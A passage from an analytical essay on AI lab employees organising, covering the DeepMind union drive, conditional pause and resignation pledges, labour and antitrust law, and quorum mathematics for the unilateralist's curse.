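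Computer Weekly also reported that DeepMind staff were considering action worldwide. They threatened "research strikes", apparently meaning they would withhold research rather than shut the office. Google's customers might not notice the missing research for months. Liguori put more emphasis on maintenance, because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people working on them continuously. But *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) quotes her as adding, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

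Google had ten days to answer the unions' letter. On 19 May it declined to recognise them voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters (2026), this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such cases, to impose recognition.

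John Chadfield of the CWU accused management of leaving the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application by the same two unions at Google UK, but in May 2026 DeepMind's spokesperson said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

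On 1 December organisers still expected a vote soon and hoped that more than half of the office, which Steinhorn puts at 1,200 people, would take part. The vote may take longer than they expected. The Central Arbitration Committee took 29 days to decide on a union's application covering a group of security and reception staff (*Acceptance Decision*, 2026) and 77 days to decide on one covering employees of a Scottish company (*Acceptance Decision*, 2026). At a similar pace, it would decide whether to accept the DeepMind application between 11 December and 28 January, and any ballot would come later.

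Even if the unions win recognition, Google will not have to discuss its military contracts with them. British law gives a recognised union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining on exactly those subjects. DeepMind described the request in the same terms when declining it, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). DeepMind now argues that employees cannot negotiate over which contracts they work on.

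A union would still give staff a standing organisation that can ballot for a strike, and a way to reach colleagues without the company's mailing lists. The second could matter a good deal, since some Google employees had never heard of the April letter against classified work. Days after new UK workplace access rules took effect, Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported that Google had also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, speak to its UK staff.

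The clearest concession so far came from a single resignation. When Liguori left, she published DeepMind's employment contract, which banned staff for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively. Employees who support the union think the bad publicity may also have made managers more careful in dealing with them.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

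At American AI companies, organising was at an earlier stage. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Mishkin announced after Coxon's resignation, grew out of an informal side project and supports organisers rather than bargaining with employers as a union would. According to The Irish Times, it aims to strengthen protections against AI's risks and help employees act together to hold a company to its safety promises. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes the coalition as supporting interested employees while it investigates other models of organising.

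One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about defence contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there. The employee also believed that some Anthropic staff were coming round to organising, partly because they feared corporate governance changes that would centralise power. This is an outsider's impression from London, and nobody has published a count of how many Anthropic employees agree.

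A group that wants to hold a company to its commitments needs to know what its members will do when the company breaks one. Two proposals try to settle that in advance.

### A pledge that binds only if others join

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have each researcher promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every listed company make the same promise. It does not specify N or K. The suggested companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could stop by taking leave, walking out, or working only on safety research.

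The inspiration was the moratorium on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Biologists who had pioneered that research agreed to halt it because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but a website would publish only a count for each company, under a label such as "Org A". The names would become public only if every company reached N. Until then an employer would not know whom to pressure.

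Suppose the list has three companies, N is 100 and K is three months.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 150 | 120 | 60 | Nobody stops, and all 330 names stay secret |
| After 40 more people sign at Lab C | 150 | 120 | 100 | All 370 signers stop for three months |

With a single quorum of 300 across the three companies, the pledge would have taken effect at the first count. Lab A would then have lost 150 people and Lab C only 60, so Lab A's staff would have helped a competitor catch up. The separate quorum for each company prevents this, but it lets the least willing workforce block everyone else.

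Adding companies therefore makes the pledge safer to sign but less likely to take effect. If each company independently has an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all of them do is 0.8³, or 51%, for three companies and 0.8⁷, or 21%, for seven. If one of the seven has only a 10% chance, the chance that all seven reach N falls below 3%. The Chinese companies could easily have odds that low, because their staff may face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job. The proposal raises the question of whether Western researchers would still take part without them.

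A fixed N also requires a larger share of staff at small companies. A hundred people would be 1% of a workforce of 10,000 but 20% of a workforce of 500. A percentage would be fairer, but organisers would need reliable counts of each company's researchers.

Signing carries little risk while the counts are far below N, so some early signers may not have seriously decided to stop work. The proposal would let people withdraw, and people could see from the public counts when the trigger was close, then either arrange their leave or remove their names. If five of Lab C's hundred signers withdrew just before the trigger, the other 365 signers would have no obligation to stop.

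According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would be useful. A high count would show that researchers are worried enough to make sacrifices, and a low one would show that governments cannot leave the industry to regulate itself. But a low count might also mean that most researchers see no need to stop. The count is also a weak test if both results support the same policy.

### Agreeing to resign over a red line

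Under the other proposal, employees of one company would publicly pledge to resign, rather than stop work temporarily, if the company crossed certain red lines. They would all sign the same text, because an employer can't plan around hundreds of slightly different personal limits.

The red lines are hard to write. Few people would give up millions of dollars in unvested shares over a minor breach, so the company would not believe a threat to resign over one. But by the time the company does something indisputably terrible, a mass resignation may be too late.

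A company could avoid triggering a conditional pledge while still doing what the pledge was meant to prevent. Suppose employees pledge to resign if the company releases a model that has failed a test for biological weapons risk, unless an independent laboratory has reviewed the model. The company could give the model to 200 customers and call this a preview rather than a release. It could also lower the test's pass mark, or hire a laboratory that gets most of its income from the company.

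Someone would have to decide whether such a move was a breach. If each signer decided for herself, some would leave and others would stay, and the threat would lose its force. Signers could instead appoint an outside panel, but it would need confidential evidence, and the company would dispute the panel's independence. OpenAI's staff did not have this problem in November 2023, because everyone could see whether Altman was chief executive.

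Signers of either agreement might want to stay anonymous until enough others had joined. A trusted third party could hold the names and tell the company only how many there were. Encrypted escrow, which keeps the names unreadable until enough people have signed, would reduce the need to trust that party. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, uses this approach to keep reports sealed until enough people have named the same attacker.

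One way to do this is secret sharing. The organisers encrypt the list of names with a number, the key, and choose a curve that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each signer receives a different point on the curve. For a quorum of three, the curve could be y = x² + 2x + 7, so that the key is 7 and the signers hold the points (1, 10), (2, 15) and (3, 22). Two signers can't find the key, because infinitely many curves of this type pass through their two points and cross the axis in different places. Only one passes through all three points, so three signers together can find the key. For a quorum of N, the highest power of x is N − 1. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic based on remainders.

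In the example with three labs, the organisers could split the key into three parts that work only when added together, and hide each part behind a separate curve with a quorum of 100. Lab A's 150 signers could recover their part at once, but the names would stay encrypted until the hundredth person signed at Lab C.

Encryption would not show that a signer worked at Lab C, and according to the May proposal itself, there may be no risk-free way to check a work email address. Managers could also ask loyal employees to sign, which would push the count past N and expose the names of people who had signed sincerely. Once the names were revealed, the signers would still have to stop work or resign.

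### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had broken this law by firing seven workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. Astral Codex Ten argues that two employees standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would count as concerted activity. Two people are enough, but protection also depends on what they are asking for.

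They must be acting to improve their position as employees. The Court accepted in 1978 that this can include political causes such as a higher minimum wage, but added that the connection to the job can become too weak. In 1953 it had let a television station dismiss technicians for handing out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes but didn't mention their labour dispute. A public letter saying only that a company's model could help terrorists looks uncomfortably similar to those leaflets. A letter asking for more staff to test the model is safer, because it is also about working conditions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees start with the issue of AI research being automated, which would eliminate their jobs.

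Once a union represents the staff, a US employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This is broader than the British list but excludes business strategy. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, though it did have to bargain over the effects on its workers. An AI company would probably have to bargain over layoffs that followed from training a larger model, but not over the decision to train it.

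The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines by their authority to do things such as hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, when this takes independent judgment. A researcher who coordinates a project is not automatically a supervisor, but one who decides who gets hired or fired probably is. The exclusion can reduce employees' leverage, because the people a company most needs to keep often run teams. The chief scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could not count on the Act's protection if they joined a strike.

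The right to strike gives workers limited protection. An employer can't fire people for striking over working conditions, but since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) it has been able to hire permanent replacements. The strikers then go on a list for future vacancies. People who strike over an employer's breach of labour law can get their jobs back. Roughly 14,000 security officers who guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorised this second kind of strike on 2 September, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The officers work for staffing agencies, which could replace them far more easily than an AI company could replace its researchers, so the officers depend much more on legal protection.

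US law also generally does not protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work but refuse some of their tasks. The mildest option in the conditional pledge, coming to work but doing only safety research, is therefore one of the riskiest legally. A complete walkout over working conditions has better protection.

British law sets stricter conditions for starting a strike but gives strikers more protection. A union must hold a ballot and give notice, and the dispute must mainly concern employment matters such as pay or duties. Employees who follow a lawful union strike call have protection against dismissal, while those who join an unofficial strike generally lose it. A strike to make Google drop the Israeli military as a customer might look political to a judge. A strike for the right to refuse certain projects would be easier to defend because it concerns employees' duties.

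### Antitrust and refusals across companies

Astral Codex Ten argues that unions could agree to slow research where executives would not dare to, because negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. The post imagines OpenAI's leaders ordering staff to build a type of model that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will build it if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's organisers could then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building it.

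The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt from antitrust law as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. Employees of competing companies can belong to one union and strike together, so a joint refusal by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would not lose the exemption merely because it involved two companies.

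It is less clear whether the exemption covers a refusal meant to protect the public. In 1980, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the usual limits on court orders against strikes still applied despite the dockworkers' political motive. In another case that year, the Court held that the boycott was illegal because it hurt businesses that had no dispute with the dockworkers. Neither ruling settles how antitrust law would treat researchers who stop their own employers' work to slow an industry. Their legal position would be stronger if their demands also covered jobs, staffing or protection from retaliation.

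Help from executives would increase the antitrust risk. In 1945 the Court refused to exempt a New York electricians' union from antitrust law because it had joined with manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors out of the market. The Irish Times reported that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. If their executives encouraged staff to arrange the same pause through unions, a court could treat it as an agreement between the companies. Astral Codex Ten suggested that employees organise to give a safety-minded company "more options", but doing so is safest when the company is not involved.

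### Shares, visas, rivals and automation

Employees would lose far less by keeping a conditional pledge than by resigning, provided the company took them back. According to figures reported in 2023, a typical OpenAI package included a $300,000 salary and $2 million in shares over four years. If the company stopped both for three months, an employee would lose $75,000 in pay and $125,000 in shares. If she resigned halfway through the four years, she would lose her job and $1 million in shares.

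The risk is much greater for employees on work visas. The May proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad. Some have become citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B visas have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. Nonprofit research organisations exempt from the annual visa cap could offer to hire them, but would need real work for dozens of researchers at once and a great deal of money to pay them.

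Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, is more hopeful about unions. His comments on X persuaded at least one sceptic that a union of AI researchers was possible. Other supporters point out that a union contract can deal with many of these problems by requiring a good reason for dismissal, helping with immigration and letting shares keep vesting during a strike. A strike fund can also replace some lost pay. But a union has to win these contract terms first, which is hardest while its members are still afraid to strike.

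Astral Codex Ten replies that legal protection matters little to researchers this scarce, because firing dozens of them, each worth tens of millions of dollars, would be a disaster for the company. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, adds that companies already fear losing staff and recruits who come to see them as "the bad guys". This fear gives employees some leverage even without a strike.

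Smaller groups are more exposed. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The three said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they denied. They also warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on their colleagues. Concerted activity would not necessarily have protected them, since an employer can still fire people who leak genuine secrets.

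Rival companies limit how long a stoppage can usefully last. In a discussion of the May proposal, one commenter estimated that the companies least likely to cooperate were two to five months behind the leaders. If that was right, the leading companies could have stopped for two months without losing their lead, but a year's pause would have needed staff at xAI to join. Dropping reluctant companies from the list would make the trigger easier to reach but limit organisers to a shorter stoppage.

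Automation threatens all these plans. The same commenter worried that progress might come to depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author answered that the labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect. DeepMind employees gave Steinhorn the same reason for unionising now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

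## Whether acting together answers the unilateralist objection

The proposal for a conditional pledge did not say how many signers each company would need. Organisers would choose that number partly for leverage, but it also affects how well the group is protected from the misjudgement of its most mistaken member. If a small quorum gives good protection, employees acting together can answer the unilateralist objection in a way that a lone dissenter can't.

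### What a quorum can do

Suppose that the twenty people at the engineer's company who have seen the test results each make up their own mind. Each has a 5% chance of backing a harmful step and a 60% chance of backing a good one, and the step goes ahead if at least k of them back it. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the chance that a group of n people approves a proposal under such a rule:

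h = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j).

Here p is each person's chance of backing the step, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. The formula adds the chances of exactly k supporters, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n.

| Quorum out of 20 | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Almost always |
| 3 | 7.5% | Almost always |
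| 11 | Almost never | 76% |
| 20 | Almost never | Almost never |

The unilateralist's curse arises when anybody can act alone. Requiring two more supporters cuts the risk of a harmful step from 64% to 7.5%. A good step still almost always goes ahead, because on average twelve of the twenty people will back it. This is a strong argument for joint action. The engineer needs only two colleagues who independently reached the same conclusion, so she doesn't have to defer to a majority or rule out a leak altogether.

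She could do even better with a quorum of six, which is the best choice for this group if good and harmful steps are equally likely and matter equally. With five supporters out of twenty, a step is more likely to be harmful than good, but with six it is about 94% likely to be good. With a quorum of six, a harmful step would go ahead about once in 3,000 times, and a good one 99.8% of the time. Even if a harmful step did a hundred times as much damage as a good one did good, the best quorum would rise only to seven.

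Requiring a majority is stricter than these employees need, because they are already cautious. Each rejects a good step 40% of the time but backs a harmful one only 5% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best quorum for such cautious people is no more than a majority, unless harmful proposals are much more common or more serious than good ones. It could be higher for people who are quick to back anything.

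The quorum also has to grow with the group, though more slowly. Among 200 people with the same error rate, about ten would back a harmful step by mistake, so a quorum of three would be almost useless. At a company of 10,000, about 500 people would mistakenly sign a harmful pledge, so a quorum of 100 would give no protection against error, even though 100 signatures might sound impressive in a headline.

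### When everyone is misled together

The twenty colleagues all read the results of the same test, so if it was faulty, they could all make the same mistake.

Dietrich and List (2002) study this problem in juries in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. According to the classical jury theorem, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if jurors' errors are independent and each juror is right more often than not. But if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, every juror sees the same hair, and adding more jurors doesn't make it less misleading.

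In Dietrich and List's model, the truth produces a body of evidence, and the jurors interpret that evidence independently. A larger jury gets closer to the best possible interpretation. But its chance of reaching the correct verdict approaches, and can't exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Discussion doesn't necessarily help, because the model can count everything the jurors say to each other as part of the shared evidence.

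For the engineer's group, suppose there is a 3% chance that faulty results lead all twenty to back a harmful step, and that otherwise they err independently as before. The risk is now 0.03 + 0.97h, where h is the risk from independent errors alone. This comes to 65% for a quorum of one, 10% for three and just over 3% for six. No higher quorum, even unanimity, brings it below 3%. Requiring more than six signatures therefore barely reduces the risk, but it makes good steps harder to take.

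There is a similar limit on how sure anyone should be. In their 2004 version, Dietrich and List prove that even an unlimited number of jurors may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the engineer initially thinks a leak is as likely to be good as harmful. The test results would favour leaking in 90% of cases where it is good and 3% of cases where it is harmful. Even if a thousand colleagues read the results and agreed with her, she should be only about 97% confident that the leak is good. To be 99% confident before doing something irreversible, she needs different evidence, such as a second test by people using another method.

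A large group of employees can easily be too confident when its members rely on the same evidence. Shared interests, like those of OpenAI's staff in 2023, can have the same effect. This is not an argument for acting alone, since a lone employee who trusts a faulty test is just as wrong as a group that does.

### Whose agreement counts

The calculation also assumes that the twenty colleagues are the right people to ask. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest a vote among those able to take the step, but they raise several doubts about whether this is the right group. In one of their examples, two of the three agents able to act think acting would be best, but almost all of the millions of people affected disagree. A majority of the three would hardly justify going ahead. The voters could instead be everyone competent to judge the step, or everyone it affects.

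A vote can also leave out people because of what they already believe. Someone who decided long ago that a project was a bad idea may never have gained the means to carry it out. At an AI company, people who thought the work was too dangerous may never have applied, and others have resigned. The remaining staff probably have a more favourable view of the company's plans than equally well-informed outsiders. The staff of a company that recruits people because they worry about AI might have the opposite bias.

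The paper suggests excluding some people who could act from the vote. If one of five countries insists on going ahead whatever the others decide, it seems unfair to give it a vote that binds only the other four. For the same reason, an organiser could reasonably deny a vote on leaking to an engineer who plans to leak whatever the result.

A staff that agrees among itself may still be only one actor among several. Bostrom and colleagues note that when countries each follow their own laws on a matter that affects the whole world, the most optimistic country can still go ahead alone. The same can happen with companies. Suppose seven AI companies independently discover the same dangerous capability, and the staff at each vote on whether to publish the details so that outsiders can prepare. Each vote requires a high quorum, so only the 3% risk of a mistake shared within the staff remains. If these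 mistakes are independent between companies, the chance that at least one company publishes something it shouldn't is 1 − 0.97^7, or about 19%.

The 2023 OpenAI letter doesn't fit this example, because no other company's staff could have brought Altman back. In a dispute over who should manage OpenAI, it is reasonable to treat the signers as many people with a right to be heard. But the nonprofit's mission was to benefit humanity, and the public had no vote. The staff were closer to a single interested party on the question of whether Altman's dismissal served that mission.

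### The opposite mistake

With a quorum of twenty, a good step would go ahead about once in 27,000 times, because any one person could stop it. This is the veto form of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god whom the ruler of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. He had to stay in the underworld because one giantess refused to weep.

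Under the principle of conformity, someone who alone stands in the way of a project should ask how good it probably is, given that she is the most pessimistic person involved. An engineer whose refusal to work would stop a release therefore has a reason to hesitate before refusing. If several engineers must agree before any of them refuses, the first table applies to the refusal, and a small quorum makes them unlikely to block a safe release by mistake.

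Requiring many signatures has a greater downside when people fear personal blame. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* examines committees whose members care about having personally voted the right way as well as about the result. Its example is the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. A member who votes for a drug that turns out to have severe side effects loses esteem for that vote. In a large committee, one vote rarely changes the outcome, so the fear of blame can easily outweigh the small chance of affecting the result.

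If an employee signs a warning and the danger turns out to be imaginary, she may have to explain why she signed, while colleagues who didn't sign usually have nothing to explain. A letter that falls short of its quorum may therefore have failed because it was unwise or because signing it was uncomfortable. A high quorum makes the second kind of failure more common.

### Requests and decisive acts

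In the model, a step happens as soon as enough people back it. Most of the letters described so far worked differently, because a petition leaves the decision with somebody else, who can refuse. A leak ends secrecy whether or not anyone else agrees, and a mass walkout comes close to forcing the outcome if the company can't operate without the people who leave. Whether others can still refuse may matter more than how many people take part.

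The arithmetic partly supports this view. Suppose that any one of the twenty can send a request to a regulator, who considers it once. The regulator wrongly grants 10% of harmful requests and correctly grants 80% of good ones. A harmful request then succeeds about 6% of the time, because there is a 64% chance that someone sends it and a 10% chance that the regulator grants it. A good request succeeds about 80% of the time. One worried employee with a competent reviewer is about as safe as three who act without a reviewer, although the reviewer also rejects some good requests.

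Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher whose computer model finds a molecule that might treat malaria but also predicts possible side effects. Many other researchers are screening molecules too. She should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages meant to find such dangers. An employee who takes a concern to a regulator also relies on later stages.

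On this view, it is understandable to worry less about Jacob Coxon's resignation than about the letter that 747 people signed at OpenAI. Coxon acted alone, but everyone who read his post could ignore it. The OpenAI staff acted together in large numbers, but they left the board with almost no choice.

However, this view assumes that the person receiving the request wants to do the right thing and can tell what that is. A chief executive who profits from a contract may refuse good requests as readily as bad ones. In April 2026, Google employees asked Pichai to turn down classified work, and he signed the contract the next day. Their request therefore did no harm, but if they were right, leaving the decision with him protected nobody.

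A letter threatening resignation is a request with a little pressure behind it if 2% of a company's staff sign it, but an ultimatum if 97% do. As a letter gains signatures, it becomes less likely to reflect one person's mistake, but the recipient becomes less able to correct a mistake that the signers share.

Sometimes even one person may have enough leverage. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying in February 2026 to think of a way to end Google's contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. He reasoned that Pichai might listen if a few people who were hard to replace were ready to leave. Then he remembered that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had publicly criticised ICE. "Maybe I didn't even need 10 engineers, I just needed one," he wrote. But he was puzzled that Google had the contracts if Dean cared so much and had such leverage, and he recognised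 that nobody can keep getting their way by threatening to quit. If one such person's threat did work, it would have the force of a mass walkout, but only one person would have had to agree to it.

Whether people can undo an act also matters. Organisers can end a three-month stoppage early if they learn they were wrong, but nobody can take back the published details of a dangerous capability. Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is worst for irreversible steps but also affects reversible ones, because people waste effort undoing each other's decisions. Altman's removal and return, for example, unsettled OpenAI's customers.

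The distinction is useful, but it can't replace a quorum. A letter to a competent regulator hardly needs a second signature to be safe, though more signatures may make it persuasive. The closer an act comes to settling the matter permanently, the more people should have to agree to it independently, and the weaker the case for drawing them all from one company.

### Criticisms of the principle of conformity

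The unilateralist objection rests on the principle of conformity, so if the principle is wrong, lone dissenters don't need to answer the objection. Much of the evidence against the principle comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed it. They admit that when the principle is tested against history, "it is not at all clear" that following it would have made things better. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his peers with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. In an earlier draft, circulated in 2013, Bostrom and colleagues also wrote that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, which they called embarrassing.

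*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others to the list. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the urge to conform already hold people back from acting alone, and that the principle would make this worse. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than unilateral failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included people without access to the papers, many of whom would have supported him.

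A reader who commented on the essay has a better answer. The model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, but many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed. Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, had even less reason to defer to slaveholders. The principle doesn't require anyone to conform with people who have different aims or whose interests are at stake. This resolves much of the difficulty with the historical cases, but it also gives AI company employees a reason to discount the restraint of colleagues, who may own shares worth millions of dollars.

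The worry that people already conform too much is harder to dismiss. According to *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), people who conform more than they should when deciding on their own may conform about the right amount when the curse applies. Adding a deliberate principle to that instinct could make them conform too much. Suppose fear keeps four out of five would-be leakers silent, so that each of the twenty has a 1% chance of leaking when it is harmful and a 12% chance when it is good. A harmful leak then happens 18% of the time and a good one 92% of the time. If they also require a quorum of three, the harmful leak almost never happens, but the good one happens only 44% of the time.

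The 2013 draft considers two reasons why past unilateralists may have done well. If they were lucky, people should still adopt the principle. But if the curse was offsetting a bias towards conformity, and that bias persists, removing only the curse could make things worse. The draft also warns that the principle could help powerful groups stick together. A mafia cartel is less dangerous when each boss is willing to leave whenever he thinks best. Similarly, a company doing something harmful is easier to stop when its employees don't all wait for one another to act.

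Armstrong accepts the theory but points out that laws, markets and scientific institutions often work well even though many individuals misjudge things. For example, most entrepreneurs with unpopular ideas are wrong, but society benefits from letting them try. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has not yet built such protections. In 2016 he wrote that future AI fell into all three categories.

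This supports the objection against lone dissenters at AI companies in the case of irreversible leaks. But Armstrong was also writing about companies. A large technology company can give a new product to a huge number of people before any government reacts, so he advises it not to rely on its own first judgment. An AI company that releases a model despite doubts from its rivals and the public is also acting unilaterally. Even a single employee who objects may make the company act less unilaterally.

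The last criticism is mathematical. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse applies to people who skip the correction described earlier, in which someone deciding whether to publish a risky paper treats the others' silence as evidence against publishing. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, silence would no longer reveal anything, and each person should go back to trusting their own judgment. People who favour publishing can escape this circle by each doing so only with a certain probability.

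In the essay's example, fifteen people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly, and good and harmful papers are equally likely. Each person who favours publishing should then publish about 15% of the time.

| How the fifteen decide | Harmful paper appears | Good paper appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own impression | 99% | Almost always |
| Each corrects for the curse without talking | 43% | 82% |
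| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 98% |

Correcting for the curse individually more than halves the risk, but voting nearly removes it. The essay criticises the curse but agrees that collaboration works far better, which makes its criticism one of the better arguments for acting together. It cites mixed evidence on whether people make such corrections. In one experiment, individual jurors behaved in line with the strategic reasoning, but the theory predicted group verdicts less well. Firms bidding in US federal auctions behaved very rationally, but they can practise on many auctions, while an employee considering her first leak has had no practice.

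### The cases compared

In the real cases, the share of staff who joined is a poor guide to what they achieved. About 5% of Google's staff got most of what they wanted over one contract in 2018, while a handful of former OpenAI employees helped keep the nonprofit in control by persuading two attorneys general. Who made the final decision, and how much they had to give up to agree, seem to have mattered more. The comparison is rough because the demands differed greatly and other pressures contributed to every success.

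The result of the 2024 right-to-warn letter is the hardest to classify, because its signers were not the only people pressing for change. AIWI, an organisation that campaigns for whistleblower protection at AI companies, traces several bills, including California's SB 53, partly to a separate complaint about OpenAI's restrictive agreements. It also reports that five US senators wrote to Altman about the matter. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's internal whistleblowing channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

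| Case | Demand | Share of staff | Who kept the final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | About 5% | Google's executives | Google didn't renew the contract and limited weapons work until 2025 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Replace the board and reinstate Altman | 97% | The board in law, the staff largely in practice | Altman returned and three directors lost their seats |
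| Right to warn, 2024 | Four commitments to protect people who raise concerns | 13 people, five of them current employees | The companies | Companies made partial changes; a later state law granted some protections |
| Support for SB 1047, 2024 | Sign the bill | About 113 to 120 current and former employees of several companies | California's governor | He vetoed it |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | Nine or ten former employees | Two attorneys general | The nonprofit kept control, but the restructuring went ahead |
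| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | About 0.3% and 1% | The companies' executives | Both signed military contracts; OpenAI later tightened its limits on surveillance |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | About 0.3%, later 0.5% | Google's executives | Google signed the next day |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI | Roughly 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind | The US government | The president rejected a slowdown; two companies agreed to admit outside evaluators |
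| Google DeepMind union, 2026 | Recognise two unions | 98% of the union members who voted; share of all staff unknown | Google, then the Central Arbitration Committee | No recognition by early December |

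## Herding, pressure and what a count of signatures shows

A quorum protects a group from one member's mistake only if the members decide independently. Coworkers talk to each other, see who has signed and worry about their jobs, so a letter with 700 names may represent far fewer than 700 independent judgments.

### From signatures to independent judgments

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the mathematical reason for trusting large groups if the members' errors are independent and each member is right more often than not. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a larger group is less reliable, and those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

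People in real groups rarely make independent errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a secret vote stops people's votes from influencing each other, but it can't remove common causes such as shared evidence, shared methods, or a noisy or overheated room that impairs everyone's judgment.

The psychologists Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula that Clemen and Winkler derived in 1985. It shows how many independent experts would be as informative as n experts whose opinions are correlated:

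effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If a single estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m, and the average of n estimates whose errors have correlation ρ has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

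| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number for 20 signatures | Effective number for 747 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 747 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between signers' judgments were only 0.1, the 747 signatures on the OpenAI letter would carry about as much information as 10 independent judgments. Twenty signatures would carry the equivalent of about 7, and adding signers could never raise the total above 10.

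Nobody has measured the correlation among the signers of any of these letters. The formula is also meant for numerical estimates, while a signature is a yes from someone who chose to give it, so the results are only a rough guide. But a correlation of 0.1 is not high. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6, which would make the thirteen equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Studies of experts in sports, economics and medicine found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Some of this agreement presumably arose because the forecasters were partly right, so their errors were probably less correlated than their forecasts.

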